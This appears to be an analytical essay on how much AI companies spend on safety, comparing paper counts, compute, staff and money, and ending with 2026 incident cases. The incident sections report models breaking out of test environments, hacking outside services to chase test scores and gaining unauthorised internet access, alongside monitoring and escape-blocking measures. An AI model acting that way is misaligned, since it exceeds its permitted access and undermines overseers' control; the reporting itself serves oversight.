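*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers research on every stage of a model's life. It draws on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A keyword search followed by a check with a language model reduced these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The language model then put each paper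 in one of eight categories.

Many of the papers had authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit among those institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. By this measure, about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and both categories grew markedly. Few dealt with the effects of products on users or society, and research on bias had become largely a university subject. Testing research can cover models in use. When the researchers had two AI models examine the testing papers, estimates of the share that dealt substantively with deployment ranged from 15% to 35%. They found only four papers in the whole database on moderation and filtering, which are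 among the main safeguards on commercial chatbots.

The concentration on pre-deployment work is partly a result of how the categories were defined. Strauss and colleagues labelled one of the eight categories "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so a paper on why chatbots flatter their users could count as pre-deployment research even though the flattery happens in a product. They noticed that several papers on flattery and persuasion were in that category or others, and ran a separate keyword search for high-stakes subjects.

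In the study's best-known result, that search found that only 4% of company papers, against 6% of university papers, mentioned subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright or factual errors. Counted fractionally, this was 67 company papers and 217 university papers. The largest group of company papers, 24, dealt with accuracy problems such as invented facts and coding errors. Customers notice these quickly, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. Without that group, the shares fall to roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural subjects such as flattery and persuasion, and none examined addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

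The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, and many of the matches were unrelated to safety. A paper on predicting share prices would match the word "financial", and only 18% of the finance papers were also safety papers. The search could also miss a study of loneliness among chatbot users if its abstract lacked the chosen words. The figures therefore show that companies seldom published on these subjects, but they don't measure how much safety research concerns deployment.

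The data also have smaller problems. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they missed a very widely cited OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. They also left out system cards, which contain many of the companies' safety tests. They give three different names for the OpenAI model they used to sort the papers, which makes the study harder to repeat.

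Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk. Companies may also avoid publishing evidence of harm that could help someone sue them. A simple count cannot separate these explanations. The universities' share is probably also low because they lack the records of real conversations and failures that only developers hold.

### Safety's share of company publications

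Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to track how safety's share of each company's output changed over time, which neither of the previous two studies was designed to do. He used 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while Google DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate the trend.

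Finke's data only weakly supported a ranking common in AI safety circles, which puts Anthropic first and OpenAI level with Google DeepMind. Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily and OpenAI's had risen, so someone judging by recent output alone might rank the two equally. Google DeepMind's share was lower and had improved slightly. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the order is uncertain, apart from any question about what the posts represent.

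Finke acknowledges that his method counts a post on a company's front page the same as an entry in a paper index, though the two differ. He also acknowledges that Anthropic may have done as much safety research as before while its product teams posted more. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke's program did not search. One reader's list of omissions includes work on deceptive models and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Readers also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share even if it has no bearing on how the company divides its work on Gemini.

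The second objection, which applies to any share of published research, is that companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a developer does 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the capability projects. Safety would make up 10 of its 18 publications, or 56%, although it was only 20% of the projects. If the developer then became more open about capability research, its safety share would appear to fall.

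Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of his exercise, but it measures something different because it grades companies' safety practices. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. Such a grade gives some indication of the quality of the work, but a large company could earn it with a small part of its budget.

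### Why the counts differ

The three studies measure different things, though they are sometimes cited as if they didn't. Delaney and colleagues sorted only safety papers, so they give no figure for safety as a share of all research. Strauss and colleagues do give one, but they count privacy and bias as safety, and they compare companies with universities. Finke's figures come from titles alone and cover a longer period for OpenAI than for the other companies. Anthropic did not exist when OpenAI published its first posts in the sample, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what all these companies were competing over.

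The definition of safety can change the results as much as companies' behaviour does. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its safety class covered alignment, interpretability and security for highly capable systems, along with misuse and catastrophic risk. Most work on social bias went under ethics, and general reliability had its own class. By this narrow definition, safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics (6.0%). Counting bias or reliability as safety would have raised the total and changed the mix of topics.

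Silva also had a second model sort a sample of the papers to check how much the result depended on the classifier. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep for further study. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A human reviewer agreed with the main model in 29 of 34 disputed cases. Such errors probably don't affect the broad trend, but they may affect small differences between categories.

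### Whether the gaps have closed

Newer counts cover the whole research field, so they only partly update the 2024 study of three companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The table shows how many safety papers dealt with topics on which Delaney and colleagues had found almost no papers.

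| Topic | Delaney and colleagues: 80 company papers, 2022–2024 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety*: 2,328 safety papers, 2019–2026 | Silva: 2,182 safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 | 19 |
| Agent foundations, one part of safety by design | 2 for all of safety by design | 27 | 37 |

Multi-agent safety has become a small field, but it accounts for only about 2% of the safety papers in the larger count. Control, which Delaney and colleagues expected to grow, remains almost absent. The two newer counts are not independent, because Silva's ten conferences include the other count's three and both counts used DeepSeek language models. Both also assigned each paper only one main topic, so a control study that relied on red-teaming could have been counted under red-teaming.

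Work inside companies has probably moved further than these counts show. OpenAI isolates and monitors models in training, which is a form of control even though it doesn't use that term, and Anthropic's planned tests on deliberately misaligned models would count as work on model organisms. Conference counts also miss blog posts, workshop papers and preprints, where much of the work on these topics appears. Even so, most of the growth at conferences comes from people outside the established safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation, developer or funder on the researchers' list.

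There is less sign that the deployment gap has closed. Silva found that only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems and 1.1% used data from participants, compared with 4.8% and 9.8% of ethics papers. Silva was mainly concerned with racial harm, and none of the safety papers' abstracts named Black communities. This is partly because most papers on bias count as ethics under the narrow definition of safety. But papers on the catastrophic risks central to that definition were also rare. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together made up 28 papers, or 1.3%. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training.

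Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and found that the public had more information than ever on AI use and possible effects on jobs. The public still could not learn how common most harms and serious incidents were. Safety disclosure is also limited for AI agents, which act through tools and memory that tests of the underlying model may not cover. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers identified 13 agents with very high autonomy, and that the developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

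### From papers to effort

Very few employees of AI companies write papers regularly. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done, and his team looked at 317 private AI companies that had each been worth more than $1 billion. They searched for papers on any subject with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half of the companies had none. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had produced five or more such papers. The team did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review is slow.

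Counts of published research are especially likely to miss work on product safety. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) includes an account by Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that many people there worked on safety systems. They focused on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read). Most of this work, he wrote, was never published. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. If both are right, OpenAI's papers understate its work on current systems relative to its work on successor systems.

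Other accounts suggest the opposite bias in some teams. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. An adjustment that suits one company may also be wrong for another. Two Anthropic researchers described publication as a fairly free choice, limited mainly by the time it takes to write a paper, whereas Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers by April 2025.

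Companies have commercial reasons to keep safety research secret. A safety technique can be a selling point, or give a company a head start if regulation tightens. A company may also prefer not to reveal an effective safeguard that it considers too expensive to use. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats these motives as partly speculative and suggests that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, may explain most unpublished work. Some secrecy also protects the public from attackers.

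Commercial secrecy can extend to work done by outsiders. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what external evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Chinese developers disclose very little. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models from nine leading companies. The companies may have tested many of the others privately.

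Even a complete list of papers would be a poor guide to staff time. Under the fractional method, a company gets credit for half a paper if one of its employees writes with one academic, and for one paper if 50 of its employees write together. The second paper earns twice the credit but may have taken a hundred times as much work. Weighting by citations does not help, because citations measure influence. The totals also depend on the rule for assigning credit. In the count of three conferences, Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 safety papers, but the company led only 42. Its senior researchers may have spent an afternoon on some of the others and months on the rest.

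These problems weaken the claim that companies neglect the safety of current systems. Supporting that claim would require evidence about moderation teams, abuse investigators and engineers, as well as people who publish papers. Figures on staff and compute can provide some of that evidence. The problems matter much less for Strauss and colleagues' main complaint, which is about what the public can know. If a developer studies how its chatbot affects vulnerable users and doesn't publish the results, its own customers may benefit, but other developers can't learn from the work and nobody outside the company can check it.

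## What figures on compute, staff and money show

Figures on compute, staff and money can cover work that never becomes a paper, such as unpublished experiments and the wages of moderators and abuse investigators. But companies seldom release these figures, and most of the ones they have released are percentages. The same company's safety work can come to 4% by one calculation and 19% by another, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what the company counted as safety work and what total it divided by.

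The compute figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published don't separate current from successor systems, or a developer's own systems from other developers'. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge came closest, because the company announced it alongside a team that worked only on successor systems.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic released its estimate of safety compute on September 17, 2026, days after Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company regards compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, and so as a possible tool in any such slowdown. An inspector can count chips and check the records of what ran on them, but can't observe how much thought a researcher gives to safety.

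Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026. According to IT之家, the estimate excludes work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. Both exclusions lowered the figure, so the company calls it conservative.

Excluding mixed work could make the safety share look much smaller. If, for example, 10% of research compute went to projects with benefits of both kinds, counting half of that as safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%. The figure also leaves out the classifiers, which mainly protect models that people are already using. The 6% is therefore probably weighted towards research for later models, and it doesn't cover all of Anthropic's safety work on Claude.

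Anthropic also monitors the AI agents that do its internal work. One system checks their actions before they carry them out. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 actions. If Anthropic counts those checks as classifier compute, the 6% excludes them too.

News reports disagree about what another figure in the release, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI systems, which would be twice safety's share of Anthropic's research compute overall. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research and development compute used for such research, so it would measure automation rather than safety's share. IT之家's version is more likely to be correct, because its report is more detailed and appeared the day after the release, while EconoTimes published its own more than five weeks later.

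In IT之家's version, safety took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and 6% of all Anthropic's research compute that week. AI-driven research therefore used at most half of the total, since a larger share would put its safety work alone above 6%. Large training runs may account for much of the rest. They use many chips and count mostly as capability research, which would explain why safety's share is lower when they are included.

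A single week is also a weak basis for estimating a year. For example, a company might use 6 units of compute every week for safety research and 94 for all other research. If a training run that needs 40 units ends and the company uses its chips to serve customers instead, safety's share rises to 10% (6 out of 60), although safety researchers have no more chips than before. If the company instead starts an additional run that needs 50 units, the share falls to 4% (6 out of 150). Safety's share therefore depends on the training schedule as well as on how much the company cares about safety.

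Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. Some of that shift would happen without any more safety research, because cutting capability research raises safety's share. Such a rise would still reflect real safety effort, since the company would have accepted a delay, but it would not mean more safety experiments or staff.

Anthropic presents the measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access to data comparable to what its own risk assessors see. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also discussed reserving compute for safety work, as OpenAI had promised to do three years earlier.

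### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. OpenAI wrote that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI or prevent one from going rogue.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it, according to about six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. The team got far less than 20% in the regular budgets, and the company's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,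 took part in the decisions.

The team did produce some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips prevented more ambitious projects. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The sources agreed on the size of the shortfall but not on when it began. Five said access to chips became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Several also thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to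 win arguments over compute. If so, the pledge by itself did little to secure compute, and the team had to bargain for chips each quarter like any other group.

It was also unclear what OpenAI had promised. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% of the 2023 stock in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. "Secured" compute could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

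OpenAI later wrote, in a 2024 letter, that it had committed at least 20% of the compute to AI safety over several years, that it had always intended this for work across the company and not for one team, and that it was still honouring the commitment. Kahn's sources knew about one team's budget, so their accounts don't show whether OpenAI kept this broader promise.

The 2023 wording fits the narrower promise better, since OpenAI made the commitment while announcing a specific team and its goal. On that reading, the compute was for successor systems. If the promise was broader, OpenAI could count safeguards for ChatGPT and keep the promise in full without giving any particular share of the compute to the problem that prompted it.

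After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out an approach that Kahn summarises as testing models under development more and relying less on theoretical work on making future models safe. Both kinds of work concern successor systems, but testing mainly helps with the next model, while the Superalignment team was preparing for much more distant ones.

A later, more specific figure puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. It comes second-hand from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by the New Yorker. The figure isn't directly comparable with the pledge if the New Yorker measured the team's share against OpenAI's compute at the time, because the pledge was a share of the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

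### What each percentage divides by

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of a company's total as the total grows. The table shows this for a hypothetical company whose compute triples every year, giving 20% and 5% of its starting compute as shares of its total at each date.

| Time since the pledge | Capacity, relative to the start | 20% of the starting stock | 5% of the starting stock |
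|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| One year | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Two years | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Three years | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If OpenAI's compute triples every year, a promised amount that began as a fifth of the company's compute is less than 1% of it after three years (0.2 / 27). OpenAI's actual growth has been fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier. The world's supply was also growing, so OpenAI's capacity grew faster than its share did.

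Growth also affects how to interpret the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team ten months after the pledge. At the growth rate in the table, the company's capacity would by then have been about 2.5 times the starting stock, so 20% of the starting stock would have been 8% of capacity, and 5% would have been 2%. The New Yorker's figure would therefore be far below the most generous version of the promise, but perhaps not far below the version that gave 5% a year.

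The version that left most of the compute until the fourth year would have burdened OpenAI the least. If the imaginary company handed over 1% of the starting stock in each of the first three years, it would owe 17% in the fourth, or only about 0.6% of its capacity by then. Researchers would get the same number of chip-hours, but too late to help with any model built in the meantime. Late compute is arguably worth more because researchers could study systems closer to the ones they worry about, though this argument is weaker if the dangerous system arrives before the compute.

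Anthropic's 6% avoids the problem of a fixed stock because both parts of the fraction come from the same week. But it is a share of research compute only. If research used a hypothetical 70% of the company's compute, the same safety research would account for 4.2% of the total (0.70 × 0.06).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard format for disclosing compute and illustrates it with an invented company. The company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capability and 4% for other research. Customers use 21%, including 2% for conversations that are later used in training. Classifiers that look for misuse take 4%, and 7% is idle. The company could truthfully publish any of the percentages in this table.

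| What the company reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research that does not improve capability, as a share of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| The same research, as a share of research compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| The same research plus classifiers, as a share of all compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Classifiers, as an overhead on customers' use | 4 / 21 | 19% |

The second result is almost the same as Anthropic's 6%, but partly by coincidence. Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety, and Anthropic treated mixed work similarly. However, research that doesn't help capability isn't necessarily about safety, so the 4% in the example could include other projects.

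An overhead, as in the last row, is the extra compute that a safeguard adds to the work it protects. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring is an overhead, so we can't conclude from Anthropic's 6% that OpenAI does more for safety. The total compute that monitoring adds depends on how much work the company monitors. A 20% overhead adds 2% to a company's total compute if the monitored work takes 10% of that compute, and 12% if it takes 60%.

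Compute figures also depend on how efficient a safeguard is. The overhead of Anthropic's weapons classifier fell from 23.7% to about 1%. If customers used 21% of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, that would reduce the classifier's share of the company's compute from about 5% to about 0.2%. Measured by compute alone, safety effort would fall steeply, even if customers were just as well protected as before. Conversely, a wasteful safeguard raises the total without making anyone safer.

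### Staff

Headcounts depend less on training schedules, but counting safety staff requires deciding who works on safety. In the March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Airliners on such routes usually seat about 150 to 400 people, so the comparison implies a few hundred at most. Olson called the estimate rough and concluded that investment in safety roles looks like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

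A few hundred safety staff would be a small share of the workforce. OpenAI alone had about 4,500 employees in 2026. Even if 300 safety staff all worked there, which they don't, they would make up less than 7% of the company.

The number could still be several times too low or too high, depending on what counts as safety work. Outsiders who count roles usually have to rely on job titles and team names, which can leave out an engineer who blocks account takeovers or include a safety team researcher who spends most of the week making a model more useful. Calvin French-Owen's account of practical safety work at OpenAI suggests that a count limited to alignment researchers would miss much of the work on current systems. Olson's own concerns include errors and effects on mental health, which are largely problems with products already in use.

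A reorganisation can also change the apparent number of staff working on a problem without changing anyone's work. The Superalignment team had about 25 members left when OpenAI dissolved it. A count by team name would have shown OpenAI's staff on superintelligence falling from about 25 to zero, but the number still working on the problem was probably somewhere in between.

By May 2024 at least six safety researchers from various teams, besides Leike and Sutskever, had left OpenAI within a few months, according to Kahn. That August, a Fortune (2024) article about departures from the company's AGI safety work named eight researchers, including co-founder John Schulman. Losing eight people is serious in a field this small. A headcount also gives each person equal weight, although a co-founder who can persuade executives to give a team more chips may help it more than several new recruits would.

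Job advertisements can serve only as a weak check on such estimates. They show where a company hopes to grow, not how many people it already has. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a team that keeps losing people will advertise often.

Headcounts are harder to interpret as AI does more of the research. In February 2026, a month before Olson's column, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. By August it led about 26% and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, though none of the work was fully autonomous. To produce these figures, IT之家 reports, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude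 rated the degree of automation.

Claude did both the investigating and the rating, which is a weakness. But unless the ratings are badly wrong, a safety team of 30 people in August could do considerably more than a team of the same size in February. Capability researchers have the same agents, so safety hasn't necessarily gained on capability. The division of effort depends on which teams get the compute to run the agents. If IT之家 has correctly interpreted the 12%, safety's share of AI-driven research was higher than its share of Anthropic's research as a whole, and a count of human researchers would not show this.

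### Money

Chips, wages and grants can all be measured in money. Epoch AI found enough data to break down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table gives its figures in millions of US dollars. The last two rows are calculated from those figures, and the bottom row is an illustration that assumes all three companies gave safety the share of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week of 2026.

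| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for running models | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included with staff | 86 | 48 |
| Research as a share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |
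| 6% of research compute, as a share of all compute | 3.6% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Those for Anthropic are less certain, and Epoch AI calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". It took them from reports in The Information, a technology news site, about the company's projections near the end of the year. The reported gross margin was 40%, so Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, paid for running models.

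None of the breakdowns has a line for safety, and an analyst can't work out the safety budget from the totals because it would be spread across all the categories. Alignment experiments would fall under research compute, while the classifiers that screen customers' messages would fall under the cost of running models. Researchers and moderators would be staff costs, and grants or payments to outside testers would probably count as other costs.

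The bottom row of the table also shows that a company's business affects how much it appears to prioritize safety. Z.ai spent very little on running models for customers, so almost all its compute went to research. If Z.ai and Anthropic gave safety the same share of research compute, safety's share of total compute would be noticeably higher at Z.ai. Anthropic's share would also fall if it won more customers, even if its research stayed the same.

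A rough calculation suggests that staff could account for as much of a developer's safety spending as compute. If safety had used 6% of Anthropic's research compute in 2025, that compute would have cost about $250 million. If safety had also taken 10% of the $2.9 billion spent on staff and other costs, that would have added $290 million, bringing the total to about 5.5% of the company's expenses. At 20% of staff and other costs, the total would have been about 8.5%. Both staff shares are guesses, and a reliable count of safety staff would narrow the range more than a more precise figure for compute.

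Company accounts could in principle provide better numbers. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. US companies must file this form before selling shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. But US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development spending, not how they divide it between safety and capability. Any such split would be voluntary, and the company would choose its own definition of safety.

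The filing does show how Anthropic presents safety to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. But a prospectus is a poor guide to actual spending, because lawyers write it with lawsuits in mind, for readers interested in profits. The filing's cash figures are more informative. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute.

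With $131 billion in cash, Anthropic could easily afford more safety researchers. A hundred more, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would cost less than 0.1% of that sum. The limits are more likely to be the supply of experienced people, the chips they would need and how much management wants to expand the work. The compute commitments are about six times the cash, so safety research would still have to compete for chips with work that brings in revenue.

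The cost of delay is the hardest to find in these figures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. At the 2025 rate of spending, two weeks of Anthropic's research compute cost about $160 million. If the company stopped all research for two weeks and left the chips idle, it would waste nearly two-thirds of a year's spending on safety research at the 6% share, but the money would appear in its accounts as ordinary research spending. In practice, a company would move most of the chips to other work, as OpenAI could during its partial pause in August 2026. Postponed revenue and a smaller lead over rivals would not appear in the accounts as costs.

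## Cases in which incidents moved resources

A company's accounts seldom show what a delay cost, but after an incident the company may say publicly what it stopped and why. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed work on successor systems after models under test broke into other organisations' computers. In 2025, OpenAI began adding protections to ChatGPT after a family sued over a teenager's death.

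### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, a safety group OpenAI brought in afterwards, attributed the behaviour to a drive for high test scores rather than a longer-term scheme.

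OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

A second reason for caution emerged on August 7, when test results did not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and the hold on its largest planned run. It was using smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence about the models' behaviour before going ahead.

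Much other work on Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure computing environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so safety's share of the work on Astra probably rose for a while, even if no team's budget changed.

The more lasting change was in monitoring. Before the breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, internal use of frontier models and their reinforcement learning, and did not monitor all training and other runs in which models used tools. Afterward, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and of every use with tools for Astra. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

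This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute for running a model) of the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so the company pays for it and its researchers have fewer chips for other work. Customers may still be affected indirectly if better models reach them later. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no figures.

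In September, despite the August measures, an internal research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report from October 23, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1. By then it had barred internet access during frontier training. METR and Redwood still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October.

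OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

It is less clear what happened to the largest run, which OpenAI put on hold in August. The Reuters report describes frontier training in general and does not mention that run, so the run may have restarted in October, changed form or stayed on hold. The Astra line continued, and by November *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, linked to GPT-6 Astra as one of the company's latest models.

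新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote on November 30 that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They also complained that they increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed the same standards. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the disadvantage, because it wants common rules that would bind its rivals. But two halts and a postponed release within about two months would set back any company with close competitors.

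Outside reactions to the August pause were mostly favourable, with reservations. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it could be a guide for handling later safety concerns, as Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom considered it a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. If he is right, the delay also helped OpenAI keep staff, which would have partly offset what the company lost by pausing.

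Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had met resistance to publishing, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing. The September incident supports his second point, since a two-week pause in reinforcement learning had not closed the gaps.

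### Anthropic from August to November 2026

Anthropic at first appeared to take the opposite course. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two.

But on July 30 Anthropic reported three cases of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of the institute's tests. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its own, which it discusses in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

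Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reported that the company had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause covered the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It probably overlapped with the mid-August statement but is compatible with it, since Anthropic stopped only certain environments and had denied needing a broader pause. Anyone who compared the companies in mid-August would still have underestimated how much Anthropic was restricting its training.

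Anthropic also paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside organisations and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt precautions. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of testing and most reinforcement learning, although some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

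These changes are good evidence that the incidents redirected effort. Anthropic had spent the spring on a company-wide security project and acknowledges that the project overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. After the incidents, the company worked on that gap.

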